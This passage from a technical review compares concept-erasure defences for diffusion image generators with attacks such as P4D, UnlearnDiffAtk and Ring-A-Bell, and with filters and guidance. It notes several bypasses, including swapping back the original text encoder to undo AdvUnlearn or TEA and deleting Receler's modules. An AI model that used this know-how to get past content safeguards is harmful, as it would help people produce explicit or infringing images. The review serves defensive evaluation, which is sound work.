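On the commercial services, each prompt produced up to three images and succeeded if any of them showed explicit nudity. People checked the images that Gemini had flagged. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

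| Service | First stage, Gemini | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, Gemini | Second stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84 | 5.16 | 24.44 | 13.33 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 10.28 | 5.72 | 15.80 | 9.47 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 2.32 | 1.52 | 5.06 | 3.27 |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10 | 40.1 | not run | not run |

Human checking removed nearly half of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3 in the second stage, and more than half in the first. The automatic rate of 24.44 per cent would have been badly misleading on its own, even though it came from the best judge in the DALL·E 3 comparison. The confirmed rates may be slightly too low, because nobody checked the images that Gemini hadn't flagged.

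These rates describe a determined attacker who has already learned what works from thousands of attempts. The first stage used 2,500 images and the second another 1,500. The 13 per cent violation rate for DALL·E 3 therefore does not apply to an ordinary user's requests.

White Circle's headline comparison of RISE's 13.33 per cent with near zero for the earlier attacks also exaggerates the difference. RISE's figure comes from its second stage and is the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in three tries, while RPG-RT's 0.3 per cent is a share of single images. RPG-RT's rate rose to 1.7 per cent when it trained with the Gemini judge. The closest comparison to that figure is RISE's first stage, where Gemini found a violation for 11.84 per cent of prompts. This is equivalent to between 3.9 and 11.8 per cent of images, depending on how many of each prompt's three images were violations.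 RISE was therefore between two and seven times as successful as RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 when Gemini judged both, in a test that RISE's developers designed and ran.

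## Erasure methods trained to withstand attack

When an attack finds an input that makes the model generate the church again, the developer can train the model on that input. Adversarial training does this repeatedly. Researchers first used it to protect image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. An attack alters the pictures during training, and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. From 2023, several groups adapted the idea to concept erasure.

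Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\in\mathcal S}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')$$

The inner search looks through a set of allowed inputs S for the one, c*, that best restores the concept in the current model. The outer update changes the weights θ so that c* stops working. A second term in the outer loss protects other pictures:

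$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here r is a harmless prompt, θ* stands for the original weights, and γ sets how heavily the training penalises changes to harmless predictions.

In the one-dimensional example, ESD changed the prediction for "church" from 1 to −1 but could leave some other input at +1. The inner search finds that input, and the outer update lowers its prediction to −1 too. The next search, on the updated model, might find an input that still gives +0.8. Training ends after a fixed number of rounds, even if such inputs remain. It uses only inputs in S, so a red team would start with inputs outside S.

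Most of these papers measure utility with two scores, using ordinary captions from the COCO collection. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its caption, and higher is better. FID depends on the reference set and the number of pictures, so only differences within one paper mean much. For example, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 16.7 in one paper and 14.0 in another.

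### Searching around the concept's name

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights alone and inserts a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers have 0.37 per cent as many parameters as the U-Net and are trained to match ESD's target. The inner search adds free embeddings after the concept's name and adjusts them until the erased model predicts what the original model predicted for the name alone. This is P4D's objective without the restriction to real tokens. To protect the rest of the picture, Receler uses attention maps to locate the concept and penalises any change the erasers make outside that area.

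The researchers erased ten everyday classes one at a time and had ChatGPT write 50 indirect prompts for each, such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane". A detector found the erased class in 17.6 per cent of Receler's images, compared with 39.9 per cent for ESD, 42.4 per cent for UCE and 87.9 per cent for the original model. Training Receler without adversarial embeddings raised its figure to 26.3 per cent, so they accounted for only part of the improvement. FID and CLIP scores stayed close to the original model's.

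Under P4D, the erased class appeared in 13.7 per cent of Receler's images and 48.1 per cent of ESD's. Nudity appeared in 31.2 and 54.3 per cent, respectively. The paper's text gives Receler's failure rates as 34.4 and 20.7 per cent, but these are its percentage-point leads over the next-best method. Ring-A-Bell, which uses transferred attack prompts, brought back nudity in 1.1 per cent of images and violence in 59.2 per cent.

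Every adversarial input in Receler's training contains the concept's name. That may explain the result for violence, which a prompt can describe in many ways without using the word. Receler can protect a hosted service but not a model with public weights, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and anyone who downloads the model could delete the erasers to restore the original. Testing with prompts would not reveal this weakness.

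An inner search has to run at every update, and P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which use many denoising steps, are far too slow for that. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, reduced the search to a single step, chosen at random for each update. Their method, RACE, looks for a small change δ to the embedding of the concept's name:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)\rVert_2^2$$

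This is Concept Inversion's loss at one step, except that no entry of the embedding may move by more than 0.1. RACE then applies ESD's loss at c + δ instead of c. In a preliminary test on an ESD model, the one-step attack brought nudity back.

The table compares ESD with RACE, using UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack. ASRs are in per cent.

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
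|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80 | 47 | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36 | 4 | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Church | 68 | 38 | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Parachute | 60 | 38 | 19.72 | 26.42 |
| Violence | 79 | 68 | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal activity | 85 | 80 | 21.50 | 24.87 |

Kim and colleagues claim that their method lowers the success rate of the leading white-box attack of the time by 30 percentage points for nudity, and the table shows a drop of 33. This is a real improvement, but the attack still succeeds on nearly half of the prompts, and image quality falls noticeably.

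The gains on violence and illegal activity may be small because RACE searches a small box around one name, and prompts for these two concepts can lie far outside it. Erasing three related words along with "nudity" lowered the ASR only from 47 to 46 per cent and worsened FID to 30.97. Penalising changes to the weights improved FID slightly to 24.42 but raised the ASR to 62 per cent.

### Hardening the text encoder

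Receler and RACE both defend the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues also started with the U-Net, but found that adversarial training worked better on the text encoder, which led to their method, AdvUnlearn. The table shows how they arrived at this method, with ASRs in per cent for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | Part trained | Protects harmless prompts | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | – | 100 | 16.70 |
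| ESD | U-Net | No | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | No | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | Yes | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.13 | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, protecting harmless prompts restored most of the image quality but lost most of the robustness. Plain ESD on the text encoder badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures, with an FID of 59.10, although it appeared almost invulnerable to attack. AdvUnlearn on the text encoder appears less robust than that but produces usable pictures.

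The harmless prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model first removes any that might lead to nudity. This filter is important, since the ASR was 38.03 per cent without it. The weight γ controls the balance between the two goals. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the ASR from 13.18 to 36.63 per cent and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity.

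AdvUnlearn's inner search puts an embedding in front of the concept's name and adjusts it for 30 steps, using P4D's objective. For testing, the team preferred UnlearnDiffAtk because the defence hadn't trained on it. The same lead researcher had developed that attack, so the team knew how to run it. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 60 per cent against ESD and 6 per cent against AdvUnlearn. For Van Gogh's style, the rates were 36 and 2 per cent. AdvUnlearn also had a better FID than ESD in both cases.

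Training takes almost 22 hours on one GPU, with each of the 1,000 updates taking 78.57 seconds. Reducing the inner search from 30 steps to one cuts this to about three and a half hours but raises the ASR from 21.13 to 28.87 per cent.

Concept Inversion remained fairly effective against AdvUnlearn, succeeding on 39.44 per cent of the prompts for nudity, 36 per cent for churches and 48 per cent for parachutes. In some of these successes, the learned embedding may have supplied the concept, rather than the model having retained it. But AdvUnlearn's own training used free embeddings, and an embedding learned from pictures still bypassed it.

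Someone who has the weights could also bypass AdvUnlearn much more simply, by swapping Stable Diffusion's original text encoder, which is public, back in. This would restore the original model because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unedited. The developers present the swappable encoder as an advantage, because a hardened encoder can protect other generators without further training. When they moved it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack success rate dropped from 95.74 to 16.20 per cent. On DreamShaper, a customised model, it dropped only from 90.14 to 61.27 per cent.

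### Repeating the edit

RECE applies the same alternation to UCE, and both halves have a formula. After UCE has edited the cross-attention matrices, RECE calculates which embedding e would make the new matrices W come closest to the old outputs for the concept c:

$$e=\Big(\sum_i W_i^{T}W_i+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i W_i^{T}W_i^{\text{old}}c$$

The sum runs over all the edited matrices, and λ stops e from becoming too large. RECE then erases e as UCE would erase a word, calculates a new e for the updated matrices, and repeats, all without gradient descent.

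The search is fast but narrow. Each round handles a single embedding, and the formula uses only keys and values. An attack that works through the whole U-Net can find embeddings that the formula misses because they produce an image of a church through quite different keys and values.

STEREO searches more widely for attacks. It erases the concept, uses textual inversion to learn an embedding that brings the concept back, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process until it has collected several. It then uses the whole collection to erase the concept once from the original model, so the damage from the intermediate edits doesn't carry over.

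Xiang and colleagues tested both methods when they evaluated VisualErase. The table gives their ASRs in per cent for Van Gogh's style.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96 | 60 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 15.8 | 26.0 |

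By these measures, RECE does not degrade ordinary pictures, but UnlearnDiffAtk defeats it twice as often as it defeats ESD, which has no adversarial training. AdvUnlearn stops the token search but not the learned embedding. STEREO trains against learned embeddings and resists both attacks, but it has the worst FID in the table. Lu and colleagues also found, on other concepts, that learned embeddings worked far better against RECE than against STEREO.

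Concept Inversion's 8 per cent success rate against ESD is suspiciously low. Lu and colleagues' learned embeddings worked far more often against ESD-x, though on different concepts and after a long search. If Xiang and colleagues ran a weaker version of the attack, its 4 per cent success rate against STEREO would be too low as well.

### Replayed prompts and fresh attacks

How robust these methods appear depends heavily on whether the tester searched for new prompts or reused old ones. The RACE experiments on churches include both kinds of test. PEZ uses CLIP to build a prompt that matches a picture. It never uses the erased model, so its prompts are transferred attacks. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search using the erased model's weights. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

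| Church erased with | PEZ | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 58 | 68 |
| RACE | 0 | 26 | 38 |

A developer who relied on PEZ would conclude that neither model could draw a church and would see no reason to choose RACE, although RACE nearly halves the success rate of the strongest attack. But PEZ is a different algorithm from the other two, and probably a weaker one, so the gap isn't due only to searching from scratch.

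Two papers report P4D results that come closer to isolating that effect. Zhang and colleagues ran P4D as an attack on each nudity-erased model. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed an existing set of P4D prompts on models erased with the same methods. The table gives both ASRs in per cent.

| Method | P4D prompts replayed | P4D run against the model |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 71.32 | 91.55 |
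| UCE | 33.09 | 75.35 |
| ESD | 26.10 | 71.27 |
| SalUn | 5.15 | 12.68 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.10 | 19.72 |

The fresh attack succeeds more often than the replayed prompts in every row, and 18 times as often against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn looks safer than SalUn under replayed prompts but less safe under fresh ones. The replayed prompts were effective on the original model, where they produced nudity 86.40 per cent of the time.

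The two papers used different starting prompts and may have set the nudity detector differently, so the exact ratios mean little. But the detector alone probably doesn't explain differences this large. A low ASR from a replayed set of prompts is best treated as a lower limit on the model's vulnerability.

### Robustness without an attack in the loop

Two methods from 2026 get strong results without generating adversarial prompts. Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA (text encoder alignment), uses a small classifier, called a discriminator, as the attacker. A language model writes pairs of prompts, one for an image of the concept and one for a similar scene without it. The discriminator learns to use the prompts' embeddings to tell the two kinds apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the embeddings of the safe prompts close to their original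 values.

The argument for this rests on an inequality. Let R_c be how often the edited model draws the concept when given prompts that ask for it, and R_s how often it does so for safe prompts. Then

$$R_c\le R_s+\tfrac12 d$$

where half of d is the largest gap that any classifier in a suitably rich class can find between the two sets of embeddings. Suppose safe prompts produce nudity 1 per cent of the time. The best classifier flags 30 per cent of the embeddings from unsafe prompts and 10 per cent of those from safe ones, a gap of 20 points. The model will then draw nudity for at most 21 per cent of the unsafe prompts.

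This is an average over one collection of prompts, but an attacker looks for the worst prompt, which may barely affect the average or may not be in the collection at all. The inequality explains why TEA should handle ordinary requests well, but only experiments can establish how well it resists attack.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Farashah and colleagues replayed prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The average attack success rate for nudity fell from 92.58 per cent on the original model to 1.14 per cent with TEA, about the same as AdvUnlearn's 1.38 per cent. TEA's CLIP score of 30.72 was closer to the original model's 31.45 than AdvUnlearn's 29.17 was. TEA trained in about 5 seconds, while the researchers reported about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

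They also ran fresh attacks on models from which they had erased ten celebrities. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered a celebrity in 4 per cent of images from TEA, 6 per cent from AdvUnlearn, 76 per cent from UCE and 92 per cent from ESD. With 50 images per method, TEA and AdvUnlearn differ by only one image. Both resist the attack far better than methods that edit the U-Net, at least while the attacker has to go through the hardened encoder. The paper excludes attackers who change the weights, and putting the old encoder back would undo TEA, just as it would AdvUnlearn.

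Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a harder test for most erasure methods because it has a different architecture and three text encoders. TEA, which trains all three encoders, reduced the average ASR from 42.79 to 7.49 per cent, while the two alternatives tested reduced it to about 25 per cent. These figures come from replayed prompts, more than half of which failed even on the unprotected model. TEA's protection looks weaker here than on version 1.4, since it left about 18 per cent of the original model's ASR, compared with about 1 per cent on the older version. A new attack could well widen that difference.

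The researchers then moved two of the trained encoders to FLUX.1-dev, a generator from another company, without further training. NudeNet still flagged 48.10 per cent of the pictures generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts, down from 72.15. Many of the flagged pictures showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, so the team checked the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety assessment. It flagged 16.46 per cent, down from 46.84. TEA therefore reduced the share of flagged pictures by a third as measured by NudeNet and by nearly two-thirds as measured by LlavaGuard.

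VisualErase, which trains the U-Net to turn partly generated pictures of the concept into edited versions without it, has even better reported results. Xiang and colleagues tested it with TINA+ and six attacks that search over text or embeddings, and none of the seven recovered Van Gogh's style. For Taylor Swift's face, the highest success rate was 8 per cent. The team inspected all eight pictures counted as successes for Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk and found no real likeness in any of them. For nudity, only MMA-Diffusion succeeded, with one picture.

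VisualErase needs more preparation than a method that starts from a concept's name, because it requires training pictures. The team made 1,000 training pairs from 100 originals for Van Gogh, 50 pairs for Taylor Swift and 109 for nudity. With the pairs ready, erasing Van Gogh took 14.2 minutes on one GPU, about half as long as STEREO. Unlike AdvUnlearn and TEA, VisualErase changes the U-Net itself, so swapping in a public text encoder cannot undo the erasure.

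### What a score of zero leaves open

A zero success rate for attacks is only as convincing as the attacks tested. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, Ring-A-Bell's transferred nudity prompts succeeded 0.00 per cent of the time against GLoCE, a method that adds small modules to the denoising network for each erased concept. When the same team used GLoCE to erase ten celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38 per cent of the time. The concepts differ, but a developer who had seen only the first result would not have expected the second.

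Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase against a much better set of attacks, four of which use the erased model's weights. But its most impressive result depends on training the empty-prompt predictions that TINA+ uses. When they trained only on the pictures' captions, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66 per cent of cases, not far below the 76 per cent for the original model. When they trained only on the empty prompt, the recovery rate fell to 2 per cent.

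An attacker who knew this would avoid both the empty prompt and ordinary captions. They could combine the two kinds of attack by learning an embedding for the concept and using it during the inversion. VisualErase might withstand that, since its training changes shared weights, but the results in TINA+ don't show whether it would.

Robustness also depends on which layers are updated. When VisualErase updated only the matrices for the text's keys and values, TINA+ still succeeded in 46 per cent of cases. When it updated only self-attention, TINA+ failed but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 6 per cent. Updating both kinds of attention removed both weaknesses, but testing with either attack alone would have missed one of them.

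In the nudity tests, Concept Inversion succeeded on only 3.5 per cent of attempts against the original, unprotected model, but on 46.5 per cent against ESD and 49.3 per cent against AdvUnlearn. Something about the attack or the judge evidently didn't work properly on the original model. An attack that nearly always fails on an unprotected model isn't much use for certifying a protected one, so VisualErase's zero per cent against Concept Inversion is weak evidence of robustness.

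SalUn also scored zero on all six text and embedding attacks for nudity, but its FID was 31.1, more than twice the original model's 14.0. A model that is damaged enough will resist almost any attack, so a score of zero should be reported with a utility score.

### What robustness costs in image quality

Every method in this section has at least one setting that trades robustness against utility: the penalty on weight changes in RACE, γ in AdvUnlearn, and two loss weights in TEA. Across the TEA settings that Farashah and colleagues tried, the average ASR ranged from 0.41 per cent, with a CLIP score of 30.01, to 4.96 per cent, with a CLIP score of 30.97.

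Newer methods seem to resist attacks with less loss of output quality. Compared with ESD on nudity, RACE cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by 33 points and raised FID by 6.3, while AdvUnlearn cut it by 52 points and raised FID by only 1.2. TEA matched AdvUnlearn's resistance to replayed prompts while losing about a third as much of the original model's CLIP score. When erasing Van Gogh's style, STEREO raised FID by 1.8 and VisualErase by 0.7, and VisualErase did at least as well against every attack. Each comparison comes from the developers of the method that looks better, but they all suggest that models can resist attacks with less loss of quality than earlier results implied.

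Scores computed on COCO captions measure the quality of general scenes, such as kitchens, street corners and tennis matches. Erasure does most of its damage to concepts close to the erased one, and few COCO captions mention those. Erasing "church" with AdvUnlearn raised FID by only 1.4 over the original model, but Saha and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn badly damaged the model's ability to draw everyday objects it should have kept.

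The celebrity experiments with TEA come closer to testing how erasing a concept affects similar ones. The original model drew recognisable likenesses of 100 other celebrities in 89.8 per cent of images. That fell to 89.7 per cent after TEA erased one person and 82.6 per cent after it erased ten. The loss is modest, but it grows with the number of people erased, and a developer worried about impersonation would want to erase more than ten.

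A damaged model can also appear to have erased a concept successfully. If a model asked for an erased celebrity draws no face, the face recogniser finds no match and the test counts this as a success. Farashah and colleagues found that, after erasing one person, AdvUnlearn produced a detectable face in only 70.8 per cent of the images that should have shown that person, so its low recognition rate came partly from failing to draw anyone. TEA produced a face in at least 96.8 per cent of such images, however many people it had erased.

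## Erasure compared with filters, guidance and refusals

Training an erased model to resist attack usually reduces image quality somewhat. A prompt filter or an output classifier does not affect the quality of the images it lets through, because it leaves the generator unchanged, but it sometimes blocks harmless requests. A developer choosing between safeguards therefore has to compare image quality and wrongly blocked requests as well as how often attacks succeed.

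| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who can switch it off | Tests that bear on it | Cost when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The text of the request | Whoever runs the software | Reworded and garbled prompts, plus harmless ones | Blocks harmless requests |
| Refusal by a language model | The request and the conversation around it | Whoever runs the software, if the language model is a separate part | Prompts in natural language, plus harmless ones | Refuses or rewrites harmless requests |
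| Concept erasure | The model's response to certain inputs | Nobody, without retraining or replacing the edited part | Searches over prompts, embeddings and starting noise | Worse pictures of related things, for every user |
| Guidance | The noise prediction at each step | Whoever runs the software | The same searches, with guidance on and off | Changes harmless pictures, especially at strong settings |
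| Check during generation | A forecast of the finished picture | Whoever runs the software | Pictures that the checker misjudges | Alters harmless pictures |
| Output classifier | The finished picture | Whoever runs the software | Labelled pictures, harmful and harmless | Withholds harmless pictures |

Erasure targets visual concepts, so it can't target harmful writing inside a picture, such as a slur on a shop sign. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* found that safeguards adapted from other uses either missed this writing or garbled harmless writing too.

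### When the weights are public

For a developer who publishes a model's weights, what matters most is who can switch a safeguard off. Users can easily remove filters and guidance from such a model, and *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* warns that guidance may be unsuitable for open-source models for this reason. An edit to the weights lasts until someone trains the model again, although even harmless training might undo it by accident. Receler and AdvUnlearn are exceptions because a user can delete Receler's modules or replace AdvUnlearn's encoder.

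In the comparisons below, guidance often does better than erasure. That is useful to a company that runs the model itself, but it doesn't make guidance a substitute for erasure in a model that people can download.

### Guidance and erasure under the same prompts

The NSFW evaluation tested 13 safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used 5,637 prompts from four collections, the largest of which was I2P, and generated between 1 and 20 images per prompt. The researchers measured the erasure proportion, which is the share of forbidden pictures that a safeguard prevents:

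$$EP=\frac{N_{\text{original}}-N_{\text{safeguarded}}}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

If the original model produces 200 forbidden pictures and the safeguarded one produces 50, the erasure proportion is 75 per cent. The researchers identified the forbidden pictures with a model that answers yes-or-no questions about an image. They chose it after comparing the labels from four automatic methods with those from three human experts.

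In the first test, each method had to suppress nudity, violence and horror together, using 14 words to describe all three. The second test covered nudity alone. For the third, the researchers replayed 150 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity and generated ten images from each. These are the erasure proportions, in per cent, for seven of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Three themes together, all prompts | Nudity alone, I2P prompts | Nudity alone, Ring-A-Bell prompts |
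|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 71.65 | 83.06 | 6.02 |
| SLD, medium setting | 58.43 | 67.24 | 2.97 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 91.81 | 96.96 | 93.85 |
| ESD-u | 5.44 | 64.00 | 44.33 |
| ESD-x | 7.88 | 42.19 | 10.86 |
| UCE | 26.09 | 64.60 | 49.45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.58 | 72.11 | 92.05 |

ESD-u looks useless in the first test and moderately effective in the second. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning methods need different settings for each concept, so a single edit aimed at 14 words at once suits them poorly. The first column is not relevant to a developer who wants to erase only nudity.

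Even when each edit targets a single theme, its success depends on the theme. On I2P, UCE prevented 65.42 per cent of the violent pictures but only 5.07 per cent of the horror pictures, while a negative prompt prevented 74.21 per cent of the horror pictures. Violence usually involves something definite, like a weapon or blood, but horror can come from the lighting and mood of a whole scene, which an edit to particular words is much less able to remove.

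The negative prompt and SLD's medium setting had almost no effect against the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Weak guidance away from the concept may not be enough to counteract prompts that evoke it so strongly. SLD's strongest setting resisted these prompts about as well as AdvUnlearn did.

But nobody had optimised these transferred prompts against SLD. P4D and Concept Inversion got past SLD more often when their search was adapted to it.

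The strongest guidance also harms image quality the most. On 10,000 ordinary captions, SLD's FID (lower is better) rose from 24.02 at the medium setting to 33.43 at the strongest. ESD-u scored 17.77 and MACE scored 51.24. But if ESD-u's score came from the model edited to erase all three themes, it may be good only because the edit hardly changed the model.

The researchers also measured what else each safeguard removed along with nudity. They used NudeNet, which can identify individual body parts, to compare how much each safeguard suppressed breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it suppressed feet, armpits and bellies. SLD's medium setting reduced the first group by 12 percentage points more than the second. SalUn reduced the first group by 6 points less than the second, which means it removed bodies in general more than nudity in particular.

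Filtering the training data was the least effective method. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered explicit images from its training data, produced 2.16 per cent fewer forbidden pictures than version 1.4, and 12.27 per cent fewer nude ones on I2P. The ESD experiments had found a much larger improvement with version 2.0, but the two studies tested different releases and judged images differently, so it remains unclear how much the filtering helped.

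*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to copyrighted and politically sensitive images. The researchers generated two images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompt as a failure if the judge flagged either image. For each prompt, they gave the judge a written description of what would make an image unacceptable.

Editing the model's weights gave very uneven results. UCE reduced the failure rate for political content from 91.4 to 23.9 per cent, but for copyrighted content only from 82.6 to 54.5 per cent. SPEED, another editing method, reached 20.1 per cent on political content and 85.4 per cent on copyrighted content, slightly worse than no safeguard. RECE's training collapsed in both tests and left an unusable model. A filter can also miss forbidden content, but it can't ruin the generator because it doesn't change the weights.

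In the same study's tests on nudity, violence and other disturbing content, guidance had FIDs between 14.90 and 17.58, compared with 16.60 for UCE and 23.05 for RECE. In the NSFW evaluation, however, ESD had a much better FID than guidance. Neither guidance nor erasure reliably does less damage to ordinary images, and the particular method and its strength seem to matter more.

### Checking the picture as it forms

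An output classifier checks a picture after it is finished, so it can only withhold the picture. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) moved the check into the denoising process, when the picture's content can still be changed.

A half-denoised latent is too noisy to inspect directly. But the model has already estimated the noise in it, so the sampler can subtract that estimate and forecast the finished latent:

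$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise prediction after guidance, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step t. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, one entry of the latent is 1.0 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the forecast for that entry is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = 1.0.

The decoder turns the forecast into a picture, and a vision-language model checks it for the forbidden concept. If the concept is absent, generation continues unchanged. If it is present, the remaining steps use a different kind of cross-attention:

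$$(1-M)\,\text{Attn}(z_t,p)+M\,\text{Attn}^{*}(z_t,n)$$

where p is the user's prompt and n is a replacement that the developer has chosen, such as "barn" for "church". The asterisk marks a rescaling of the attention scores, which helps the replacement take effect when it has little in common with what is already in the picture. M determines where in the picture the replacement applies.

Concept Corrector checks twice, after steps 10 and 30 of 50. After the first check, M covers only the areas that match the concept. After the second, it covers the whole image, because few steps remain and some concepts, such as a painter's style, are spread throughout it.

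The check has to come late enough for the forecast to be judged, but early enough to leave sufficient steps for a repair. With a single check and the first kind of correction, nudity remained in 58.0 per cent of pictures when the check came at the very start, 12.0 per cent after 10 steps, 40.0 per cent after 30 and 53.5 per cent after 40. Using both checks lowered the figure to 4.0 per cent.

Meng and colleagues compared their method with nine others on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each concept, they used 100 ordinary prompts, with two images per prompt, and created adversarial versions with Ring-A-Bell. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, an object detector to detect birds and CLIP to identify styles. The percentages below are the share of images in which these tools detected the concept, and the CLIP scores are for images of unrelated scenes.

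| Safeguard | Nudity | Bird | Van Gogh's style | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Bird, Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 45.0 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 71 | 93 | 31.59 |
| RECE | 2.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 3 | 72 | 29.81 |
| MACE | 5.0 | 3.5 | 59.0 | 11 | 30 | 31.23 |
| Receler | 19.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 12 | 78 | 31.53 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 3.5 | 64.0 | 9.0 | 9 | 68 | 28.91 |
| SAFREE | 14.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 47 | 99 | 30.89 |
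| Concept Corrector | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 30.81 |

Without a safeguard, the model produced nudity in 61.5 per cent of images, birds in 89.5 per cent and Van Gogh's style in 99.5 per cent, and its CLIP score was 31.73. Concept Corrector is the only method in the table that did well on all three concepts. SAFREE, which removes the forbidden part of the prompt's embeddings before generation, gave almost no protection against the adversarial prompts for birds.

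The comparison is unequal in two ways. ESD, RECE, MACE and Receler each suppressed one concept at a time, while SLD, SAFREE and Concept Corrector suppressed all six concepts in the study at once, which may partly explain why SLD did so badly on birds. On the other hand, the CLIP score given for each method that changes weights is the lowest among its separately edited models, which makes those methods look a little worse.

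Concept Corrector's CLIP score fell from 31.73 to 30.81 on captions that mentioned none of the forbidden concepts. The method changes a picture only when its check finds one of those concepts, so the score should have stayed the same. Some of the pictures may really have contained a forbidden concept, such as a bird in the background. In others, the check was probably mistaken and the method altered a harmless picture. A count of false alarms would measure this more directly.

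Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts, which is not the obvious way to attack a safeguard that checks images. Meng and colleagues therefore also used MMA-Diffusion's image attack, in which the user supplies an image for the model to edit. It succeeded 19.3 per cent of the time against Concept Corrector, 27.5 per cent against SLD's strongest setting and 69.7 per cent against ESD. An adaptive attack would also search for images that get past the specific vision-language model that does the checking.

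Meng and colleagues found that ESD prevented about 27 per cent of the nudity, compared with 42 to 64 per cent in the NSFW evaluation. They used a different version of Stable Diffusion and a different judge, and chose the I2P prompts on which the unprotected model scored highest for nudity. Averaging the two results would therefore be meaningless, but in both studies SLD's strongest setting prevented far more nudity than ESD on ordinary prompts.

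### What filters catch and what they block by mistake

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often filters block harmless content and how often they miss harmful content. It tested prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 adversarial ones from MMA-Diffusion. It tested image classifiers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators. People had checked the labels in both sets.

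In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful or adversarial items that the filter flagged. The last two columns apply the measured rates to a hypothetical service that handles 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Filter | Caught, per cent | Harmless items flagged, per cent | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests stopped, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: word list | 15.58 | 1.55 | 16 | 153 |
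| Prompts: OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.83 | 0.14 | 44 | 14 |
| Prompts: Google's moderation tool | 75.88 | 9.63 | 76 | 953 |
| Prompts: GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 76.56 | 6.68 | 77 | 661 |
| Prompts: GPT-4o | 90.80 | 54.81 | 91 | 5,426 |
| Pictures: OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.99 | 0.30 | 4 | 30 |
| Pictures: Multihead Detector | 53.52 | 4.18 | 54 | 414 |
| Pictures: GPT-4o | 86.43 | 2.90 | 86 | 287 |

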